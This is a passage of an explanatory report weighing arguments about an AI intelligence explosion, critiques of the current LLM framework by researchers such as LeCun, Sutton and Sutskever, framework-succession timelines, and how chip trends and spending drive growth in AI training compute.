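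The physical limits that Thorstad discusses mostly concern chips. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more closely makes circuits harder to cool. He is right that any other route to better AI will eventually reach limits too, but a limit prevents superintelligence only if AI reaches it before it becomes superintelligent. The limits of software are largely unknown. One estimate of the best possible efficiency implies an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. The estimate relies on a formula relating model size and training data to performance, and James Tillman explains his doubts about it in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

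Thorstad's last reason extends Felten's point about chess. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues that found exponential growth in computing power came with only linear gains in performance in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad says anyone who believes they did needs to explain what "intelligence" means and why it would bring a proportionate ability to design AI.

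This is a good objection to arguments that treat computing power as intelligence. It is less damaging to the argument for a software loop, which depends on how much useful research AI can do. A model that scores only modestly higher on a test can be much more useful if it can finish experiments that it previously could not. Thorstad asks his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially. One candidate is the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, although its growth has also relied on rapidly growing inputs.

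Thorstad also disputes the arguments for an explosion. He objects that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing.

He has a more technical objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calculates how fast intelligence grows by dividing the effort going into AI by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom's explosive scenario assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which makes growth roughly proportional to intelligence squared. In that scenario, intelligence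 doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

Bostrom defended the assumption of falling recalcitrance by imagining that AI's capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, about as fast as Moore's Law and better software had improved computing. But Thorstad cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that maintaining Moore's Law took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. This undermines Bostrom's evidence. It is less of a problem for models that assume rising difficulty and a growing AI workforce.

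### Losses inside the research process

More recent critics look at how AI companies work. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects in early 2026, AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development. But he expects friction to slow progress so much that it looks closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

Part of this friction arises because the tasks that AI can automate are narrow. An agent can run experiments to reduce a model's prediction error, for instance, but a model with a lower error isn't necessarily more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the model's other abilities. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML, which tried to automate neural network design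 but never changed his job as a researcher.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answers this kind of objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He argues that AI research has many measures of success that a computer can check, and that narrow improvements often turn out to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works well for generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

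These examples show that a narrow goal can lead to a general method, but they are famous because they succeeded. Patel has other evidence that applies more directly to everyday research. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the pretraining progress than better designs did, and the main data improvements were better filtering and artificially generated text. Machine learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so it may be easier to automate than Lambert's argument implies.

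Lambert also doubts that companies can make good use of thousands of agents. A researcher may gain a lot from directing three or four, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day. That limit would disappear if AI chose the tasks, but copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas. Doubling the number of AI researchers would therefore less than double the useful work, even if the problems got no harder. Lambert adds that people will still decide which projects get expensive computing time, though he considers this a smaller obstacle.

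Steve Newman, a software engineer, argued more generally in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023) that positive feedback can still fade out. Suppose a company that spends $10 million a year on manufacturing pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3 percent more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year and needs more than 16 years to recover the cost, so the savings can't fund faster and faster research.

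Newman applied the same reasoning to AI workers. Automating half the tasks in AI research is roughly like doubling the staff, and automating 90 percent is like multiplying it by ten. He roughly estimated that full automation might multiply the workforce by 100. But the new workers would share a limited supply of chips, work on harder problems and have no superhuman examples to learn from. He could imagine progress doubling for several years, or AI only sustaining the existing pace a bit longer. He left open whether AI well beyond the level of today's researchers could cause an intelligence explosion.

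Newman proposed watching how fast AI improves relative to research spending, how advanced AI's own research becomes, how much it depends on human data, and how much it costs to run. Some of these signs now look more favourable to an intelligence explosion than in 2023. AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, and reinforcement learning lets models learn from their own attempts. But spending on hardware has also grown exponentially, and Newman would count progress that depends on such growth as evidence against an explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam is also sceptical.

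In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He is cautious mainly because a rapid explosion through the software loop would require AI to keep finding much better ways to use a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, through many orders of magnitude. He does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that this would happen.

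Erdil's opponent in the debate, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance above 50 percent. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and expects the resulting acceleration to remove current weaknesses such as the need for so much data. Erdil doubts the acceleration would go far enough.

Erdil has already moved towards the optimists. In April 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu expected the decisive changes no earlier than 2045 and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* covers an earlier discussion of some of the reasons for his long timelines. AI was making slow progress in common sense, acting independently and routine physical tasks, and he thought the long time some of these abilities took to evolve suggested that they were deeply complex.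 Erdil now predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

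## The case that AGI needs a new framework

Most of the critics in the last section ask how fast AI can improve. Others doubt that the current framework can reach AGI at all, however much computing and engineering it gets. The best known are Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet, Gary Marcus and Ilya Sutskever. All five think machines could one day match people, but they disagree with the optimists about how to get there.

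Many of their objections concern large language models (LLMs), the pretrained text predictors at the centre of the current framework. An objection to predicting text may not apply to a model that has also been trained with reinforcement learning and can use tools.

### Models of the physical world

LeCun, who won a Turing Award in 2018 for work on neural networks, left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which builds world models. A world model predicts what will happen if a system takes an action, so the system can compare actions before trying one. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said the industry was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS".

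LeCun supports his view with a calculation that appears in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). An LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 trillion bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 trillion bytes through sight. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

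However, raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a person sees usually changes little from one moment to the next, while text condenses what people thought worth writing down. People born blind become as intelligent as anyone else without this visual data. The calculation also does not show whether large networks could learn what they lack from video.

LeCun doubts that because most of what happens in the world is harder to predict than language, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He says predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable. He points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He calls LLMs "completely useless" for real signals such as video from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's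 *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), considers the driving example weaker evidence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that evolution may have given people much of what they need for vision and movement. He thinks that at five, although he had seen little of the world, he could already recognize cars well enough for driving.

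An AI that understood the physical world poorly would fall short of AGI. But it might still keep the software loop going, because AI research is done mostly on computers. For example, an AI that couldn't drive a car could still help design a better training method, perhaps even one for world models.

### Learning after deployment

Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 conversation with Patel, he argued that LLMs learn from the wrong material. Animals learn by doing something, seeing what happens and adjusting, while LLMs learn from what people said in various situations. In his view, an LLM can therefore predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and it doesn't change if something unexpected happens after its release.

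Sutton also argued that predicting text involves no goal, and that without one, no answer is better than another. Patel objected that reinforcement learning gives models goals, such as solving a mathematics problem, and that such models had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics only requires working out the consequences of assumptions, while a learner has to act in the world to discover the consequences of its actions.

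This reply does not rule out automated AI research, because a program can run a training experiment and measure the result. That gives the program both a goal and real consequences to learn from.

Sutton's objection to frozen weights is harder to answer. Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it. An agent can take notes and reread them later, but Sutton wants the experience itself to change the weights. He believes the world is too big for anyone to teach a model everything in advance, including the preferences of the people it will work with.

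Real projects can take years to succeed or fail, so a learner also needs feedback along the way. Sutton would provide this feedback with a value function, a learned estimate of how well things are going. When a chess program captures a piece, its estimate of its chance of winning rises, and the increase immediately makes it more likely to repeat the move that led to it. The same method could reward progress towards a goal ten years away.

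Patel suggested starting with an LLM and adding this kind of learning. Sutton's answer drew on his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which observed that general methods that could use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on human knowledge. He told Patel that researchers could always have started from human knowledge, but in practice they became attached to it and lost to people who didn't.

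DeepMind's game-playing programs fit this pattern. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and surpassed AlphaGo, which had also learned from human games. But board games are fast and cheap for a program to play against itself, and it can tell exactly who has won. Neither is true of running a company or a laboratory. Sutton himself describes the bitter lesson as an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

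### Learning from few examples

Sutskever's main complaint is that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". To generalize is to do well in situations that differ from the training examples. He described a model that does very well on hard tests but introduces a second bug when asked to fix one, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

To explain this, Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but companies train models the way the first student practises. Sutskever suspects that researchers also choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the public tests, which would make the models look more generally capable than they are.

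Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but programming and advanced mathematics are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Since people learn these reliably too, Sutskever infers that they have a better general method of learning. He said he had ideas about this method but declined to discuss them. He expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but he thinks the same results are possible without them, only more slowly, and he considers poor generalization the more fundamental problem.

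Sutskever said current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He expected that in five to 20 years an AI would learn as well as a person and then become superhuman. It might start out like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026) reports that his company, SSI, had raised $7 billion and was close to launching a product intended to overcome current models' memory limits and adapt to each user in real time.

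Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, makes a similar distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one. A company can give a model almost any skill by training it on enough similar tasks, but Chollet cares about how efficiently the model can infer the rules of an unfamiliar task. Chollet (2025) says in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

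The optimists' argument depends largely on how much an AI must learn from scratch to do AI research. Programming and published machine learning are among the subjects with the most training data, so an AI that learns slowly could still contribute a great deal there. But it would have few examples to copy when developing a new framework.

### Reliable reasoning

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, focuses on errors. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he complains that a model makes things up even when told not to. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. A calculator follows such rules, so it can add two numbers correctly even if nobody has ever added them before. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Belle and Marcus call this combination the most promising path to AI that can both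 recognize patterns and reason robustly.

Small errors are a serious problem in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Software tests or a proof checker can help by rejecting bad work and letting the agent try again. Unreliability is therefore a bigger obstacle to judging research ideas than to writing code that a program can test.

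In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, "genuinely impressive", but says it makes plenty of mistakes and still can't be trusted. He was discussing version 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with more capable models. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argues that companies have quietly added symbolic methods to products such as Claude Code while claiming in public that scaling is enough.

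The critics disagree about what should replace the current framework. Scientific American quotes LeCun as calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how neural networks learn, and Sutton as saying that adding hand-crafted symbols is "probably a mistake". The critics' agreement that something is missing is weaker evidence than it first appears, because several of them reject one another's account of what it is, though they could all be right that something is missing.

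### Can AI leave the framework it improves?

The final missing ability, and the one most directly relevant to self-improvement, is judgement about which research is worth doing. Suppose a company tells thousands of AI systems to research ways to lower the prediction error of its next transformer on a fixed computing budget. They test changes and keep those that lower the error. They may find the best possible settings, training data and network design for a transformer. But they would probably discard any different framework they tried, because an early version would score worse than a transformer that people have refined for nine years.

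*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a more general version of this argument. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, starts from a sketch that Albert Einstein drew in a 1952 letter. Einstein thought that no logical path led from experience to the basic principles of a theory, so scientists had to reach them by an intuitive jump (*The Socratic PAUSE*, 2026). Zahavy argues that LLMs have mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and are quickly mastering deduction (deriving consequences from assumptions), but he thinks they lack a mechanism for abduction (inventing new explanations). His example is general relativity, which Einstein developed when there was too little data to find the theory from patterns alone.

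*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests part of this claim. The researchers gave 14 models 259 problems in which the obvious way to complete a structure could violate the stated constraints. Several models rejected the obvious answer and found a correct one. But the problems supplied the constraints, and coming up with those was the harder part of what Einstein did.

Zahavy thinks AI needs simulated physical experience to make such jumps. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, doubt that this is the deepest problem. Max Planck's 1900 work on the radiation of hot objects began with a mathematical failure, since classical physics predicted infinite energy where experiments measured a finite amount. Balani and Panda suggest that AI lacks a mechanism that gives errors consequences serious enough to force it to revise its beliefs.

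*The Socratic PAUSE* notes that the limit is still in dispute, because laboratory tests have confirmed selected predictions from AI systems such as Co-Scientist. Those successes show that AI can propose useful hypotheses, but a hypothesis can be new and correct without replacing the principles of its field.

AI research also differs from Einstein's problem because experiments are plentiful. Optimists can reply that AI researchers might find the next framework by trying many unusual ideas, without Einstein's intuition. These experiments need not use much compute. Sutskever told Patel that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he roughly equated to two of today's.

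Patel pointed out that researchers only became convinced of the transformer's importance as it kept working at larger scales. A company with 50 promising small experiments still has to decide which ones to run at large scale. AI could help it decide, but this again requires research judgement.

When Patel asked Sutton what millions of AI researchers could do after AGI, Sutton objected that the question assumed AGI had already arrived. The optimists' reply is circular in the same way if finding the new framework requires an ability that only the new framework can provide. But people can supply the judgement that automated systems lack, as in Ball's picture of one researcher directing many automated juniors. They could also give an unusual framework time to develop before comparing it with the transformer.

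People also have trouble leaving a successful framework. Sutskever said scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and left more companies than ideas. AI companies could have the same problem if they reward their automated researchers only for short-term gains, but they could also assign some of them to explore new ideas. The argument that AI lacks judgement is a good reason to doubt that today's AI could find a new framework alone, but a weaker reason to expect that AI and people together would fail.

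### What counts as a paradigm shift

Here, a paradigm shift means a change of method so large that scaling and refining the current framework would not have produced it. This definition is hard to apply, for example to the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in 2024. Through reinforcement learning, they learned to write out a long chain of thought before answering, so they could use more computation on harder problems.

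Chollet considers 2024 a turning point. According to The Decoder, he describes a move from models that stay static in use to "test-time adaptation", in which a system changes its own state to handle an unfamiliar task. He credits this change with the first significant progress on ARC. On this view, critics were right that larger pretrained models would not be enough.

Yet the reasoning models were still transformers pretrained on huge amounts of data, and reinforcement learning was decades old. The companies didn't need a new kind of chip or have to start again. Optimists can therefore call the change a refinement and cite it as evidence that the industry finds what it needs in time. Even Sutskever described the growth of reinforcement learning as a shift from one type of scaling to another, though he added that he might not call it scaling at all.

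Today's framework includes that reinforcement learning stage. If companies later update a model's weights every night from its work that day, people could also argue about whether this learning after deployment is a new framework. The claim that AGI needs a new framework is hard to test, because critics can call any successful method a new framework and optimists can call it an extension of the old one. A useful prediction has to name in advance what a system will fail to do and which methods it may use, such as "A model with frozen weights will not learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person."

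### How long might a new framework take?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that even if AGI needs a new framework, that framework may not be far away. The transformer is nine years old, so by a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, it should last about nine more. Alexander also gives a 25 percent chance that an equally important advance will arrive within three years.

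Both figures follow from the assumption that today is a random moment in the framework's life. If so, the fraction of its life that has already passed, *u*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A framework that is *T* years old will have a total life of *T*/*u* years. It will end within *t* more years if *u* is at least *T*/(*T* + *t*), which has a probability of

*P* = 1 − *T*/(*T* + *t*) = *t*/(*T* + *t*)

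The probability reaches one quarter at three years, when *t* is a third of *T*, and one half at nine years, when *t* equals *T*.

The result depends heavily on how big a change AGI requires. The starting dates below come from Alexander's list of landmarks, though he applies the rule only to the transformer and deep learning.

| Most recent advance of the required size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
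|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multilayer neural network (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander uses the rows for the transformer and deep learning because people such as LeCun expect AGI to still use deep learning but not LLMs. Someone who thinks the field went wrong earlier would get much later dates from the same formula.

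The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people are asking about the transformer's successor now in response to what AI can and can't currently do. The formula uses only the transformer's age, so it leaves out that evidence. It gives a 10 percent chance of a replacement in the coming year, but if none appears in the next ten years, the yearly chance falls to 5 percent. It is strange to expect fewer breakthroughs from a field just because it has been searching for longer, especially if it keeps adding researchers.

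Alexander thinks growth in the number of researchers usually cancels out the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI will increasingly join them, so he treats the Lindy dates as an upper bound. But the next idea could arrive after those dates if it is much harder to find than the last. The formula also predicts only when another important framework will appear, and that framework might supply just one of the missing abilities.

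The 25 percent figure depends less on the formula than on the starting date. If the yearly chance of a new framework were constant and the median were still nine years, the cumulative chance would reach 25 percent after 3.7 years instead of three.

A new framework might still take years to become useful. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but Alexander says companies spent most of that time scaling up and now have the chips they need, so the next delay could be shorter. His argument is reasonable if the new framework runs well on the same chips, though it might also need new kinds of data, as LeCun's world models do.

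Finally, Alexander argues that companies have little reason to risk a new framework while the old one keeps improving. He expects that if progress stopped, they would spend a few months trying existing ideas and then resume scaling from the same point. That requires a suitable idea to exist already, but on his own list of landmarks, modern deep learning came 43 years after the multilayer neural network.

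## How much of AI's progress comes from Moore's Law, and how long it can last

Moore's Law has slowed, but chips are still improving. Even at its traditional pace, Moore's Law would account for only about a quarter of the yearly growth in the compute used to train leading AI models. Most of that growth comes from companies buying more chips, and they can't keep increasing their spending at the current rate for many more years.

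### Where the hardware trends stand

Koomey's evidence for the slowdown comes from a new processor database built with colleagues at MIT. One chart plots the average number of transistors on CPUs (general-purpose processors) each year from 1975 to 2025 alongside a line that doubles every two years.

Density is a better guide than transistor count to what engineers can still achieve, because counts can also rise when chips get larger. Chip makers name each generation after a length, such as 2 nanometres (nm) or A14 (14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm), but these names no longer match the size of any part of the transistor. In its 2026 roadmap, the Belgian research centre imec expects the actual spacing between neighbouring transistors to fall from about 45 nm in 2028 to 42 nm around 2030 and 39 nm in 2038 (快科技, *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年*, 2026). That is a reduction of 13 percent in ten years. A single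 new generation used to shrink every dimension by 30 percent, which doubled the density (James, *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*).

Because the spacing will hardly change, imec now seeks higher density mainly through smaller cells and vertical stacking (TechNews' *imec 公布製程藍圖* (2026)). A cell is a small group of transistors that performs one basic logical operation. On the roadmap, cell height falls from 64 nm in the generation planned for 2035 or 2036 to 50 nm in 2038. If the spacing falls from 42 to 39 nm over the same period, each cell will take up 27 percent less area and density will rise by 38 percent, whereas Moore's Law would require density to at least double.

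The stacking depends on a design called CFET, which puts the two types of transistor in a logic circuit on top of each other instead of side by side. In mid-2026, imec expected CFET around 2033, but by November imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, was predicting 2036. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has demonstrated a test circuit with about a thousand stacked transistors, but 快科技 notes that no company has announced a date for mass production.

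IBM is more optimistic. In June 2026 it showed a prototype with stacked transistors that it says could reach the market within five years. Chen (2026), in *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform*, reports that the company expects the design to allow at least another decade of scaling. According to Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, the prototype has nearly twice the density of IBM's 2021 prototype and is up to 70 percent more energy-efficient. At the pace of Moore's Law, density would have risen almost sixfold in those five years.

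Printing smaller features also requires new machines. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The smallest feature they can print is proportional to the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. High-NA machines raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which shrinks the smallest feature by 40 percent. Samsung has moved its 1.4 nm generation to 2029 and plans to use high-NA machines for later generations, from 2030 (Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029*). Imec thinks chip makers may need machines with an even higher aperture for 2038.

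More complicated manufacturing makes it harder to lower the cost per transistor, which James says used to fall by 20 to 30 percent a year. This cost is the price of a finished silicon wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it, so a 38 percent gain in density saves nothing if the wafer also costs 38 percent more. Manufacturers don't publish what large customers pay for 3 nm and 2 nm wafers or how many of the chips work, so outside estimates can differ even on whether the cost per transistor is still falling.

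Price-performance is still improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) reports that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the longer-run rate at about 30 percent a year. The recent growth was uneven, with price-performance hardly changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia makes Blackwell with a refined version of the process it used for the previous generation, so most of that jump came from design, packaging and shorter number formats rather than a new generation of transistors.

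Energy efficiency has improved more slowly. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) report in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that the number of calculations per joule has doubled about every 2.7 years, or risen 29 percent a year, for graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI. From 1946 to 2000, the energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years.

### Splitting the growth in training compute

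Moore's Law, a doubling every two years, amounts to growth of 41 percent a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. It estimates that training compute for AI models in general has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and attributes most of that growth to spending.

When factors multiply, their logarithms add up. The share of growth that a factor explains is therefore its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total:

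*share* = ln 1.41 / ln 5 = 0.22

Moore's Law at its traditional pace would explain 25 percent of fourfold growth, 22 percent of fivefold growth or 19 percent of sixfold growth. This assumes that transistor counts still doubled on schedule, chips cost no more per square millimetre and every transistor did useful work.

The actual sources of growth follow from Epoch AI's other estimates. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year (Epoch AI). Because training computation has grown fivefold a year, each dollar buys about 1.43 times as much computation as it did the year before. Part of the higher cost comes from longer training runs, which Epoch AI estimates have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from spending more on chips that run at the same time.

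| Source of growth in training compute | Yearly factor | Share of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on chips running at once | 2.5 | 57% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| More computation per dollar | 1.43 | 22% |

These shares are approximate. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, not a fifth. The last row is a remainder, so it includes any errors in the other rows, but it is close to the 49 percent that Epoch AI measured directly from chip sales. Cunningham and colleagues warn that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024 because companies have stopped publishing the details.

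Moore's Law accounts for only part of the last row, which also includes the gains from specialized chips and shorter numbers. If transistor density at a given cost rises only as fast as it did between IBM's two prototypes, about 15 percent a year, Moore's Law explains around 9 percent of the growth in training compute.

The end of Moore's Law would therefore have a modest effect at first. If computation stopped getting cheaper but spending kept rising as before, training compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year. The effect would be much larger once spending levelled off, because better chips would then be the main source of growth. Gains of 43 percent a year multiply compute by 36 in a decade, an increase that takes companies a little over two years at the recent rate.

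### Why a given ability gets cheaper much faster

The cost of using AI of a fixed quality has fallen far faster than the cost of computing. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games at different dates, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

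Hardware explains little of the 13-fold fall in cost. Its price-performance improves by 49 percent a year, which is less than a sixth of that fall on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from better methods, smaller models that match older large ones, and competition between sellers.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they found that the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models to reduce the effect of changes in profit margins. Any company can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After also dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they attributed the remaining gain, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

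For self-improvement, the threefold figure is more useful than the 13-fold one. A company that runs AI researchers on its own chips pays what the computation costs, so lower profit margins elsewhere in the market don't give it more researchers. Benchmark scores are also an imperfect measure of useful work. Roodman and Bye found that the decline in the cost of achieving a given score slows with time, from 75-fold a year when the score is first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

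A given level of ability quickly gets cheaper, but using the best available model has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks grew three to 18 times each year, because the models got larger and used more computation for reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, performance improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant.

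Chips' usefulness for running AI can also grow faster than their raw speed. Running an agent on a long task requires moving a lot of data between memory and processor and from chip to chip. Epoch AI built an index that accounts for this, and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The extra growth makes it easier to run many AI researchers, and it comes more from memory and networking than from smaller transistors.

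### How long spending can keep growing

MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) describes the industry as turning to "brute force", building ever larger data centres to make up for the end of easy miniaturization. Six of the largest cloud companies are on track to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice the 2025 total, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Epoch AI puts total investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of the world's economic output.

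The leading AI companies have grown faster than the industry because they started with a small share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies with a combined 20 percent share quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. After that, their compute can only grow as fast as the total supply.

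To keep computing power growing fourfold a year at that point, the industry would have to raise its spending about 2.7-fold a year, assuming that chips continue to deliver 49 percent more computing per dollar each year. Starting from 1 percent of world output, AI investment would reach 7 percent after two years and about half after four, and would exceed world output after five. Growth has to slow well before then unless AI makes the economy itself grow at an unprecedented rate.

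An optimist could answer that AI will do this. The investment loop is strong now. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI (Epoch AI). But $30 billion is only 3 percent of what the industry invests each year. To sustain the loop for another five years, AI would have to raise the output of whole economies, including the factories and power plants it needs, not just win a larger share of software spending.

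How fast AI companies can add computing power already depends partly on construction. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build (Epoch AI). If a company's need for compute grows fivefold each year, it will be 25 times larger when the site opens than when construction began. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects to reach at least ten in 2027. *Media Monitor* reports that the largest cloud companies are adding capacity faster than the electrical grid can supply power. They also need memory chips, cooling equipment and transformers, and a shortage of any one of these can leave processors idle.

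The price of computing usually falls, but demand has raised it for some buyers. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 percent that year. Better chips lower the cost of producing computation, but their owners can keep much of the benefit while supply is tight.

AI companies could run short of financing before they reach the limits of what they can build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million and expects the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue from customers is too low, companies may cut spending sharply, and progress would then depend more on better algorithms. The big cloud companies could cover little of the shortfall themselves, because their investments already use up most of their operating profits.

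Longer training runs will soon stop contributing as well. A company that wants to release a model on a certain date can start early and train for longer, but it then has to use older chips and methods. Suppose the amount of useful training it can do per month grows at a continuous rate *g*, and it fixes both at the start of the run. A run of length *L* then achieves an amount of training proportional to

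*L* × e^(−*gL*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. If budgets, chips and methods together improve 3.8-fold a year, *g* is 1.33 and the best length is nine months. Epoch AI also gets about nine months, and expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies add chips faster.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. In the paper's model, ability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency depends on how much compute researchers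 have for experiments. In this model, slower compute growth therefore slows progress both directly and by slowing improvements in algorithms, and the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

They applied this to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, which slows after about 2028. AI that succeeds at a month-long task 50 percent of the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time, the delay would be seven years.

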